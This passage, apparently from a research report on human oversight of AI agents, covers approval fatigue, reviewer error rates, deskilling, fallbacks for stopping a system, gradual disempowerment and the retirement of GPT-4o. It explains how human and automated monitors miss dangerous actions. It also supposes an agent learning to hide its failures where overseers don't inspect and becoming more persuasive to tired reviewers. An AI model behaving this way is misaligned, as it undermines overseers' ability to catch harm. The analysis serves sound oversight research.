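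In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in only 40 did they examine a risk that mattered to the task. They produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases and recognised the defect in 30 of those. One program, for example, was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them, and running the supplied example again could not expose this. People who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task and a larger share of that time not typing, so a manager who counted clicks and keystrokes could easily mistake the better overseers for idle ones.

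An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Supervising an agent can help people avoid dangers on the path it takes, but it can also make other dangers harder to see. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated web pages as a person would, on pages designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, largely because they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and lost track of the rest of the page. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan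 and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions as a result.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer may miss more dangers because she has become worse at recognising them, or because she now wants stronger evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates these two causes. In this theory, each action gives her some amount of evidence of harm. For harmless actions, the evidence follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful ones, it follows the same curve centred on a higher value, d′. The distance between the two centres, also d′, is her sensitivity, or how well she can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Her criterion is the amount of evidence at which she objects.

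Suppose a pharmacist reviews 1,000 actions by the hospital's ordering agent, 2 of which are harmful. She flags 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. On average, she raises 1.6 correct alarms and 49.9 false ones, so only about 3% of her alarms are correct. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, she spends about 26 hours to find fewer than two harmful actions.

Her colleagues complain, so she objects only when she is surer, and her false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%. Her sensitivity has not changed. It is the difference between two values of z, the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

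d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.49

Her criterion has moved from 1.64 to 2.58, which only 0.5% of harmless actions exceed. This is 0.09 above the average for harmful actions, so she now detects about 46% of them. The last column of the table shows a different pharmacist, whose sensitivity has fallen but whose criterion hasn't changed.

| | At the start | Stricter criterion | Lower sensitivity |
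|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.49 | 2.49 | 1.56 |
| Criterion | 1.64 | 2.58 | 1.64 |
| Harmful actions detected | 80% | 46% | 46% |
| Harmless actions that set off an alarm | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Alarms per 1,000 actions | 52 | 6 | 51 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 3% | 16% | 2% |

The pharmacist with the stricter criterion will look better to her employer because she raises far fewer alarms and a larger share of them are right. She saves about 23 hours of investigation per 1,000 actions but lets through about two more harmful actions in every 3,000. That may be acceptable if the agent orders bandages, but not if it orders opioids. Rest and better information might help the other pharmacist, but this one needs a reason to object more readily.

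The fall in the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands, from 17% to 5%, could reflect a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion for refusing, or both. To tell which, an organisation also has to know the false-alarm rate, which is how often the testers refused safe commands.

Automated reviewers face the same trade-off. According to Anthropic, the first stage of its classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A second stage, which re-examines the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because it can wrongly clear a dangerous action and cannot catch one that the first stage let through. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 cases.

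### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can do costly or irreversible things that nobody foresaw in testing, so people have to supervise them while they run. That requires expertise, critical judgement and an up-to-date picture of what the agents are doing. But people acquire and maintain those abilities by doing the work that agents now do, and supervision is tedious, with agents acting too fast to follow. As agents become more capable, people need to step in less often and are less ready when they do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

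They also suggest that the damage could spread to the AI system through a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because its summary reads well. The developer counts her approval as a success and trains the system on it, so later summaries become more confident and easier to skim. The next overseer then has less to make her stop and think. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval as a stand-in for careful approval. An agent that could predict which parts of its work overseers don't inspect might also learn to leave its failures in those parts.

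The evidence is strongest for the short-term part of this argument. Experiments show that people accept wrong outputs, and the results from Claude Code are consistent with users' scrutiny falling over a session. The longer-term claim rests on studies of people who use AI to do their work, including self-reports and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity during AI-assisted essay writing. People who lose a skill by leaving the task to a machine, which is called deskilling, could well become worse overseers, but these studies do not isolate the effect of overseeing.

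Some findings count against a simple decline. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the participants who reported the most experience with AI agents were no worse than the others at fixing hidden defects. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They did not check more often, but their checks were better aimed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and the experiment lasted only one session. Still, it suggests that overseeing may improve people's judgement if they find out what they missed, which overseers seldom do in ordinary work.

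Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Experienced users are evidently still engaged, but mostly in getting the work done, so we can't conclude that they would catch a dangerous action.

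Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility. They support it with research showing that users prefer AI models that flatter them, so users may approve of inaccurate answers. Nobody has yet shown that tired approvals have made a deployed agent harder to oversee. In a simpler version of the loop, which needs no training, a tool that uses past approvals to decide which permissions to grant could treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

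One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The improvement between rounds in *Looks Fine to Me* gives this objection more weight than they allow, at least where people get feedback.

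They partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and records would solve the problem. But they reply that a tired person may not read an explanation closely, that a fluent explanation can make her trust a wrong answer, and that no interface makes up for a reviewer's lack of skill. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that fits this reply. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

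Mitchell and colleagues also answer the remaining objection, that well-aligned systems will not need human oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences cannot guarantee them if the people giving the preferences have stopped judging carefully. They add that developers increasingly train on feedback from AI systems, which makes human feedback a weaker corrective. That trend also weakens the loop they describe, because fewer human approvals reach the training data.

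Anthropic's experiment raises the question of whether people should do routine checking at all. The testers caught only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. This result applies to clearly dangerous commands and inattentive reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

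### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. A developer can set limits within which an agent may act freely, or have it finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

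Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on the 10 that an automated reviewer passed on. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

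The people with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that had to approve every action and 54% in the group with the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the prompts came they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment. The session took about 11 minutes, probably too short for approval fatigue to set in, so the experiment does not test whether fewer prompts help fatigued people, who should benefit most. It does show that people who write their own rules may still leave most decisions for later.

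Overseers can also write down their own judgement before they see the AI system's. This prevents its answer from anchoring theirs and leaves a record that others can audit. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions such "cognitive forcing" reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods that work best are also often the most frustrating to use, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes. Cognitive forcing suits a decision to release a model or restart a system better than a stream of 1,000 commands, where forming an independent view each time would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

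Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. They base these proposals on research on fatigue but don't test them. Breaks take staff time, and every handover creates a new risk, because the incoming overseer doesn't know what the agent has been doing. A hospital could reduce that risk by overlapping shifts, but this would take more staff time.

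Reviewers should also not stand to gain when the AI system's output is approved. This follows from the condition that Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and an organisation can apply it without waiting for signs of fatigue. The organisation will usually need extra staff to do so, and an independent reviewer may have to guess what the person who gave an agent its task meant by it.

Planted errors are known faults that an organisation puts into an AI system's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's experiment used them and revealed a failure that the 97% approval rate could not. An organisation can use a missed error to decide when someone needs a break or retraining. A few planted errors can expose gross inattention, but measuring the detection rate reliably takes many more. The faults must never take effect, which Anthropic ensured by changing only the text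 that testers saw.

Planted errors may also make people more attentive, but this is less certain. If the pharmacist detected planted errors at the same 80% rate, adding 18 of them to the 1,000 actions would raise the share of her alarms that are justified from 3% to about 24%. She would then have more reason to keep raising alarms. The short-lived effect of visible failures suggests that planted errors would have to recur often. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could also use for other purposes, such as performance reviews. Overseers may also focus on catching the planted errors, learn what they look like, and miss real ones that look different.

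| Remedy | What it should improve | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger decisions | Time and context for each decision | Indirect and mixed | Each decision is harder, and a danger can hide in a large batch |
| Judging before seeing the AI system's answer | Independence from that answer | Experiments with mixed results | Slow, unpopular and impractical for long streams of actions |
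| Breaks and rotation | Sensitivity late in a session | Inferred from research on fatigue | Staff time and risky handovers |
| Reviewers who do not gain by approval | Willingness to object | Argument from incentives | Extra staff who may know less about the task |
| Planted errors | Knowledge of the detection rate, and perhaps willingness to object | Good as a test, suggestive as a way to improve attention | Surveillance, and errors that may not resemble real ones |

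### When a human check gives false reassurance

Governments often require human oversight without asking whether people can do it. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that people cannot perform the checks these policies require. Requiring these checks can therefore legitimise a flawed system, because vendors and agencies can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the system or accepting responsibility for it.

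The experiments on AI agents support the first claim, although some reviewers did much better than others. Green's second claim is about how institutions behave, and how strong it is depends on what an agency would have done without the check. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of harmful decisions. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the check prevents 40% of the harm. If the agency feels reassured by the check and uses the system on twice as many cases, total harm rises by 20%.

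Spatola (2026) wrote in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop was quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that, in organisations generally, people named as reviewers of AI systems may lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge a recommendation.

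Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This would shift the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution that wants to use the system. Under this proposal, the hospital group would have had to find out how many altered dose limits its pharmacists could catch in a normal week before it let the agent order medicines.

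## Keeping the skills and means to work without the system

An overseer who spots a danger still has to convince someone that stopping the system is worth the disruption. The disruption usually grows the longer an organisation uses the system, because staff get out of practice and the organisation stops paying for other ways of doing the work.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a system will cause serious harm if it keeps running, L the loss from that harm, and C the loss from stopping the system. A decision-maker who weighs only expected losses should stop the system when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

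Suppose L is 100. In the hospital group's first month with its ordering agent, the nurses can still order medicines by hand quite easily, so C is 1 and the threshold is 1%. Two years later, C has risen to 20 and the threshold to 20%. A 10% chance of serious harm would have justified stopping the agent in the first month but no longer does, even though the danger is the same and the decision-maker is just as conscientious.

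This rule applies when a stop would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, perhaps because the wrong medicines are already on the wards, the threshold doubles to 40%. If C reaches L, no probability is high enough to justify a stop. Carey and Everitt's caution condition rules out systems that people have come to need this badly.

Programmers' behaviour suggests that C is rising for them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. More developers than in an earlier round refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

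Lower pay may explain some of this, since METR had cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is also an imperfect measure of how much it would slow them. Those who had been in the earlier round took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. Either the developers were more reluctant than the slowdown warranted, or the experiment missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR thinks the second effect is substantial.

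*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea were asked to do without them for four working days. The participants put off or abandoned tasks, accepted lower standards, and underestimated how long things would take. Some turned to other people for help and found them more useful than the chatbot. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, mostly students. But one participant's remark that she could start on her postponed work "now that the study is over" shows that a brief outage is a poor test of whether people can work without AI, because they can get through a few days by waiting.

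### Do people lose the skill?

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the origin of the deskilling argument, dealt with automated process plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine running, because something has already gone wrong, but an operator who seldom runs the plant by hand loses practice. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual work, which later operators won't have done. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators take over least often.

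The argument makes two claims, that experienced people lose skills and that newcomers never gain them, and the evidence for each is quite different.

The best-known evidence on experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. Afterwards the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors, who had almost 28 years of experience on average, still worked without it on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI in the three months after.

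The study is observational, and the centres' workload changed as well as their use of AI. They carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the workload might have caused the fall in detection rates. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as they would if those centres had happened to have an unusually good few months beforehand.

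With the AI on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it. The reason is unclear. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered detection with or without the AI, and the AI could have made up part of the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas on their own, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skills had also declined.

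A newer study found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
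|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a final rate anywhere between about 23% (a fall) and about 31% (a rise), so a moderate loss remains possible. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between those phases, which could have hidden a loss.

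Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in their study had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people work without the AI again. If it does, an organisation is at its weakest in the first days of a stop, and a decision-maker who judges from those days will overestimate the harm a longer stop would do. This is a conjecture from two studies that used different measures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

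The evidence on newcomers is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging (finding out why code fails). The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

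How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. People learned less with AI, but because the quiz came straight after the tasks, it couldn't test whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant, because agents require less thought from the user.

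*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a sudden shutdown. In one experiment, 585 people worked on fractions, some with a chatbot that disappeared without warning before the last three problems. Those who lost it solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. People who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. There was no penalty for wrong or skipped answers, so a nurse with a patient waiting would presumably try harder.

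Good results with AI are also weak evidence of how well staff would manage alone. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles and found that predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated how well they later did without it.

Other results are less worrying. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises experiments of this kind, including one that detected no later loss of skill, and concludes that these experiments alone do not establish a lasting loss. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, except for users linked to elite contest teams. That study is also observational, and the elite contests may have selected people who use AI well.

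*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better answers are hard to get. Researchers can run experiments to test what people can do without AI, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover far more people but don't show how well those people can work without it.

None of these experiments involved people in charge of advanced AI. The debugging result is the most relevant to them, because if an AI company halts its own coding model, its engineers have to find the fault themselves, and they may have been leaving that kind of work to the model.

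### What an organisation loses

A person may recover a skill with practice, but an organisation can also lose the people who had it. Suppose 12 employees of the hospital group used to process 1,200 medicine orders a day by hand. Two years after the group adopted the agent, only five of them remain, and they are out of practice, so each can process 80 orders a day instead of 100. If the agent is then switched off, the group can process 400 orders a day, a third of what it needs, and after three days it has a backlog of 2,400. Replacing the other seven employees could take months, and the written procedures may describe screens and forms that no longer exist.

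A hospital cannot close its wards while it catches up on orders. If no more than 400 orders a day are urgent, it can handle those first and keep running for a while. But an order that could wait on Tuesday may be urgent by Friday, so each day without the system does more harm than the one before.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why organisations let this happen. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to rivals that hand more over to AI. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and workers have less reason to invest in learning a task once they expect a machine to take it over. The hospital group might stop teaching manual ordering a year before the agent arrives, so skills can disappear before anyone has used the system.

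Relying on one supplier creates risks that staff training cannot remove. The customer can lose the system without choosing to, as Anthropic's customers did when the US government's order led to a worldwide shutdown of two models. It may also be unable to drop a faulty model without losing other services from the same company. A second supplier helps only if the two do not fail together. In November 2025, as Oh and colleagues recount, an outage at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Two competing products may also run on the same model and share its faults.

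### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole societies. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have so far needed human work and thought to function. As AI replaces human labour, people lose both kinds of influence. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to look after its workers than one funded by taxes on wages.

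Losses in one area then spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or any group seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and that the loss could be effectively irreversible. In the decision rule, society's C would keep rising through steps that each seemed sensible, until hardly any danger justified a stop.

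Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most serious reply. Davidson disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, arguing that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that handing decisions to aligned AI systems, roughly those that do what people want, could increase people's effective control. Davidson also asks why people could not respond to the problems as they emerge, and guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

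The first part of this reply is persuasive for someone who owns a loyal and capable system, since she does not lose influence merely because the system does the work. It is less persuasive when the system is loyal to a company or a ministry, whose interests can differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. The second part depends on people being able to manage, at least for a time, without the systems that cause the problems, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that ability.

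*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress. A stop that people could sustain would interrupt that progress. The experiments on doctors and programmers do not settle a dispute about whole economies, but an organisation can at least check whether it still has a way to replace the system.

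### Building a fallback

A fallback lowers C, the cost of stopping. Suppose it cuts the hospital group's cost from 20 to 5, which lowers the threshold for stopping from 20% to 5%. If the chance of losing 100 is 10%, a group without a fallback keeps the agent running and bears an expected loss of 10. A group with a fallback stops the agent at a cost of 5, so the fallback saves 5. If the chance is 30%, both groups stop, and the fallback saves 15. If the fallback costs 1 a year to maintain, it covers its maintenance with one 10% alarm every five years or one 30% alarm every fifteen.

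A named person has to be responsible for keeping the organisation able to work without the AI system, with a deputy for nights and holidays, a budget, and the authority to take staff off other work for practice. That person's first job is to list what would be lost if the system were switched off. In a hospital, for example, the ordering screens might still work, but without drug interaction warnings, stock forecasts or the ranking of urgent orders. The list should also cover other software that depends on the system's output. The organisation can then decide which work must continue, how many errors it can tolerate, and how quickly staff must have the work under control, for example within 30 minutes.

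The people who would do the work by hand have to practise on real cases. If they process 5% of orders manually and each takes twice as long, total staff time rises by 5%. Where a system outperforms the staff, some practice cases will also turn out worse, which may harm patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, for example, found polyps more often with AI than after they gave it up. The hospital can limit this risk by having staff practise on orders where a second person can catch a mistake before the medicine reaches a patient.

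Some tasks have no manual method, either because the work is too fast for people or because nobody ever did it without AI. The fallback then has to be simpler software, an older model or a reduced service, and it needs testing as much as a manual method does.

### Testing it

The organisation should decide how long it must be able to run without the system. Ideally, this would be the time it would take to diagnose a serious fault or bring in a substitute. Seventy-two hours is a reasonable start, because it includes three nights and several shift changes, which staff can't easily cover with overtime and goodwill. But it is too short for many faults. The hospital group's agent was off for just under three days, and nobody had found the cause when it came back on.

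Testing can begin with staff talking through the first day without the agent, hour by hour, which takes little effort and reveals missing phone numbers and passwords. Next, one ward can work by hand for a shift while the agent runs in the background. Only a supervisor sees the agent's output, and steps in if a patient is at risk. The last step is a full trial, with the agent off everywhere for the whole 72 hours. Only this trial will reveal a dependence that nobody had listed, such as a delivery schedule that another program builds from the agent's forecasts.

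A full trial should take place in an ordinary week with the usual staff, since extra people would hide any shortage. The hospital should record how long staff took to regain control, how many orders and errors they made, how much overtime they worked, and how large the backlog was at the end. Without the backlog figure, a ward that postponed half its work would appear to have coped. If managers conclude that a full trial would be too dangerous, an unplanned stop would be even more dangerous, so they should reduce the agent's role until a trial is safe.

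Full trials are expensive and therefore rare. Between them, an inspector can expose a fallback that exists only on paper without switching anything off.

| Claim on paper | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "Staff will switch to manual working" | Ask everyone on tonight's shift when they last did the task by hand |
| "A named manager is responsible" | Ring the deputy at three in the morning and ask what happens in the first ten minutes |
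| "Written procedures are in place" | Give them to a recent recruit, with a real case and no other help |
| "A second supplier is available" | Put a day's work through its product, and find out which model and cloud service it runs on |
| "The service can run for 72 hours" | Ask for the staff rota for the third night |

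## Attachment to AI systems and moral concern for them

A fallback lets an organisation do without an AI system's work, but some people want to keep the system itself. They may have become attached to it, or believe that it has interests and that switching it off could wrong it. An organisation can reasonably try to keep attachment out of a decision to stop a system, but it can't treat moral concern the same way, because the concern might be justified.

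### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Many users liked its warm, informal manner, which came partly from its training. OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to the model, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made GPT-4o too flattering.

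On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed the decision less than 24 hours later, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which chief executive Sam Altman quickly promised paying users their model back and it returned a few days later. The following week OpenAI made GPT-4o available to all paying subscribers without requiring them to change their settings, and Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported.

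OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It explained that it had improved the personality of its newer models in response to the complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

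The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted the model. It is a share of all ChatGPT users, but only customers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Even 0.1% could have amounted to hundreds of thousands of people. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described their reaction as a revolt, caused partly by the newer model's colder personality.

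The protests continued after the retirement. On 28 February more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with hundreds of paper cranes. The main petition grew from 21,900 signatures in February to 23,930 in October. Over the same period the campaigners reduced their demands. They first demanded the model's return to ChatGPT, then called on OpenAI to publish the model's weights, and by July some would have accepted a promise not to delete the model. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to 量子位.

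The retirement was also incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o stayed available through the company's API, the interface that lets other software use its models. It is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A determined user could keep talking to the model for 11 months after its official retirement.

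OpenAI reversed its first withdrawal of GPT-4o almost at once and its second one lasted, but too much had changed in between for the case to show why the outcomes differed. By February, OpenAI had given users notice, its newer models were warmer, fewer people were choosing GPT-4o, and the lawsuits had made it more expensive to keep. OpenAI had also presented the August change as a product upgrade, so reversing it did not mean abandoning a declared safety measure. The case does show that attached users can get a stop reversed without any authority over it, because a company that depends on their business may give in.

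### What the protesters wrote

Three researchers have analysed what people posted about the change. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers the first 48 hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers nine days in August 2025, and Wu's study covers eight months.

| Study | Posts | Who coded them | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150, mostly from X: 74 in Japanese and 76 in English | The author and a language model | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English posts |
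| Lai | 1,482 in English with the #keep4o hashtag, from 381 accounts | Two people | 27% |
| Wu | 61,846 in 38 languages with the hashtag, from 6,270 accounts | GPT-4o mini | 15% of intelligible posts gave trust or the relationship as a reason to keep the model |

The percentages differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Naito put each post into a single category and included any that depicted the model as a partner or friend. Wu counted a post only if it used the relationship as an argument for keeping GPT-4o. Most posts gave no reason for keeping it, and 37% of those that did cited the relationship.

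Lai's coding is the most dependable. Two people read every post and agreed closely, although 59% of the posts fitted none of their ten categories. Naito reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82 between the author and the language model, but also disagreement on 18% of posts. These figures can't both be right, because 18% disagreement means 82% agreement before correcting for chance, and the correction lowers it. With Naito's categories, the corrected figure would be about 0.70, which is still respectable. Wu checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts, and not that of themes or demands. The model that did Wu's coding is also a smaller model from the same family as the one in dispute.

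Attachment was one of several motives. In Lai's sample, 13% of posts described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around GPT-4o, and 6% described both practical dependence and attachment. Many people also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to invoke users' rights (28% against 15%), but were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. A company could avoid some of this anger by keeping the old model available for a while after replacing it, but it has less freedom to do so if the old model is dangerous.

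We can't tell from these shares how common attachment is among ChatGPT's users. People who didn't mind losing GPT-4o had little reason to post under a hashtag for saving it, and those who did post were writing for an audience, which may have rewarded dramatic grief. A few accounts also posted heavily. Lai's 381 accounts averaged almost four posts each, and Wu's averaged almost ten. If 500,000 people were using GPT-4o each day, Wu's accounts would make up at most about 1% of them.

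Protesters' descriptions of a model are also weak evidence about its safety. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times on each of three models and had an automated judge score the replies out of 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and the newer GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. But GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis, averaging 9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

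GPT-5-mini did worse on one measure because it was more likely to give advice better left to a professional. It was also not the model that most GPT-4o users moved to, and an empathy score may not capture the humour or phrasing that a user had grown fond of. Still, someone who found GPT-4o comforting could not see the crises it missed in other people's conversations. The people who decide whether to withdraw a model need evidence of these failures as well as its users' testimony.

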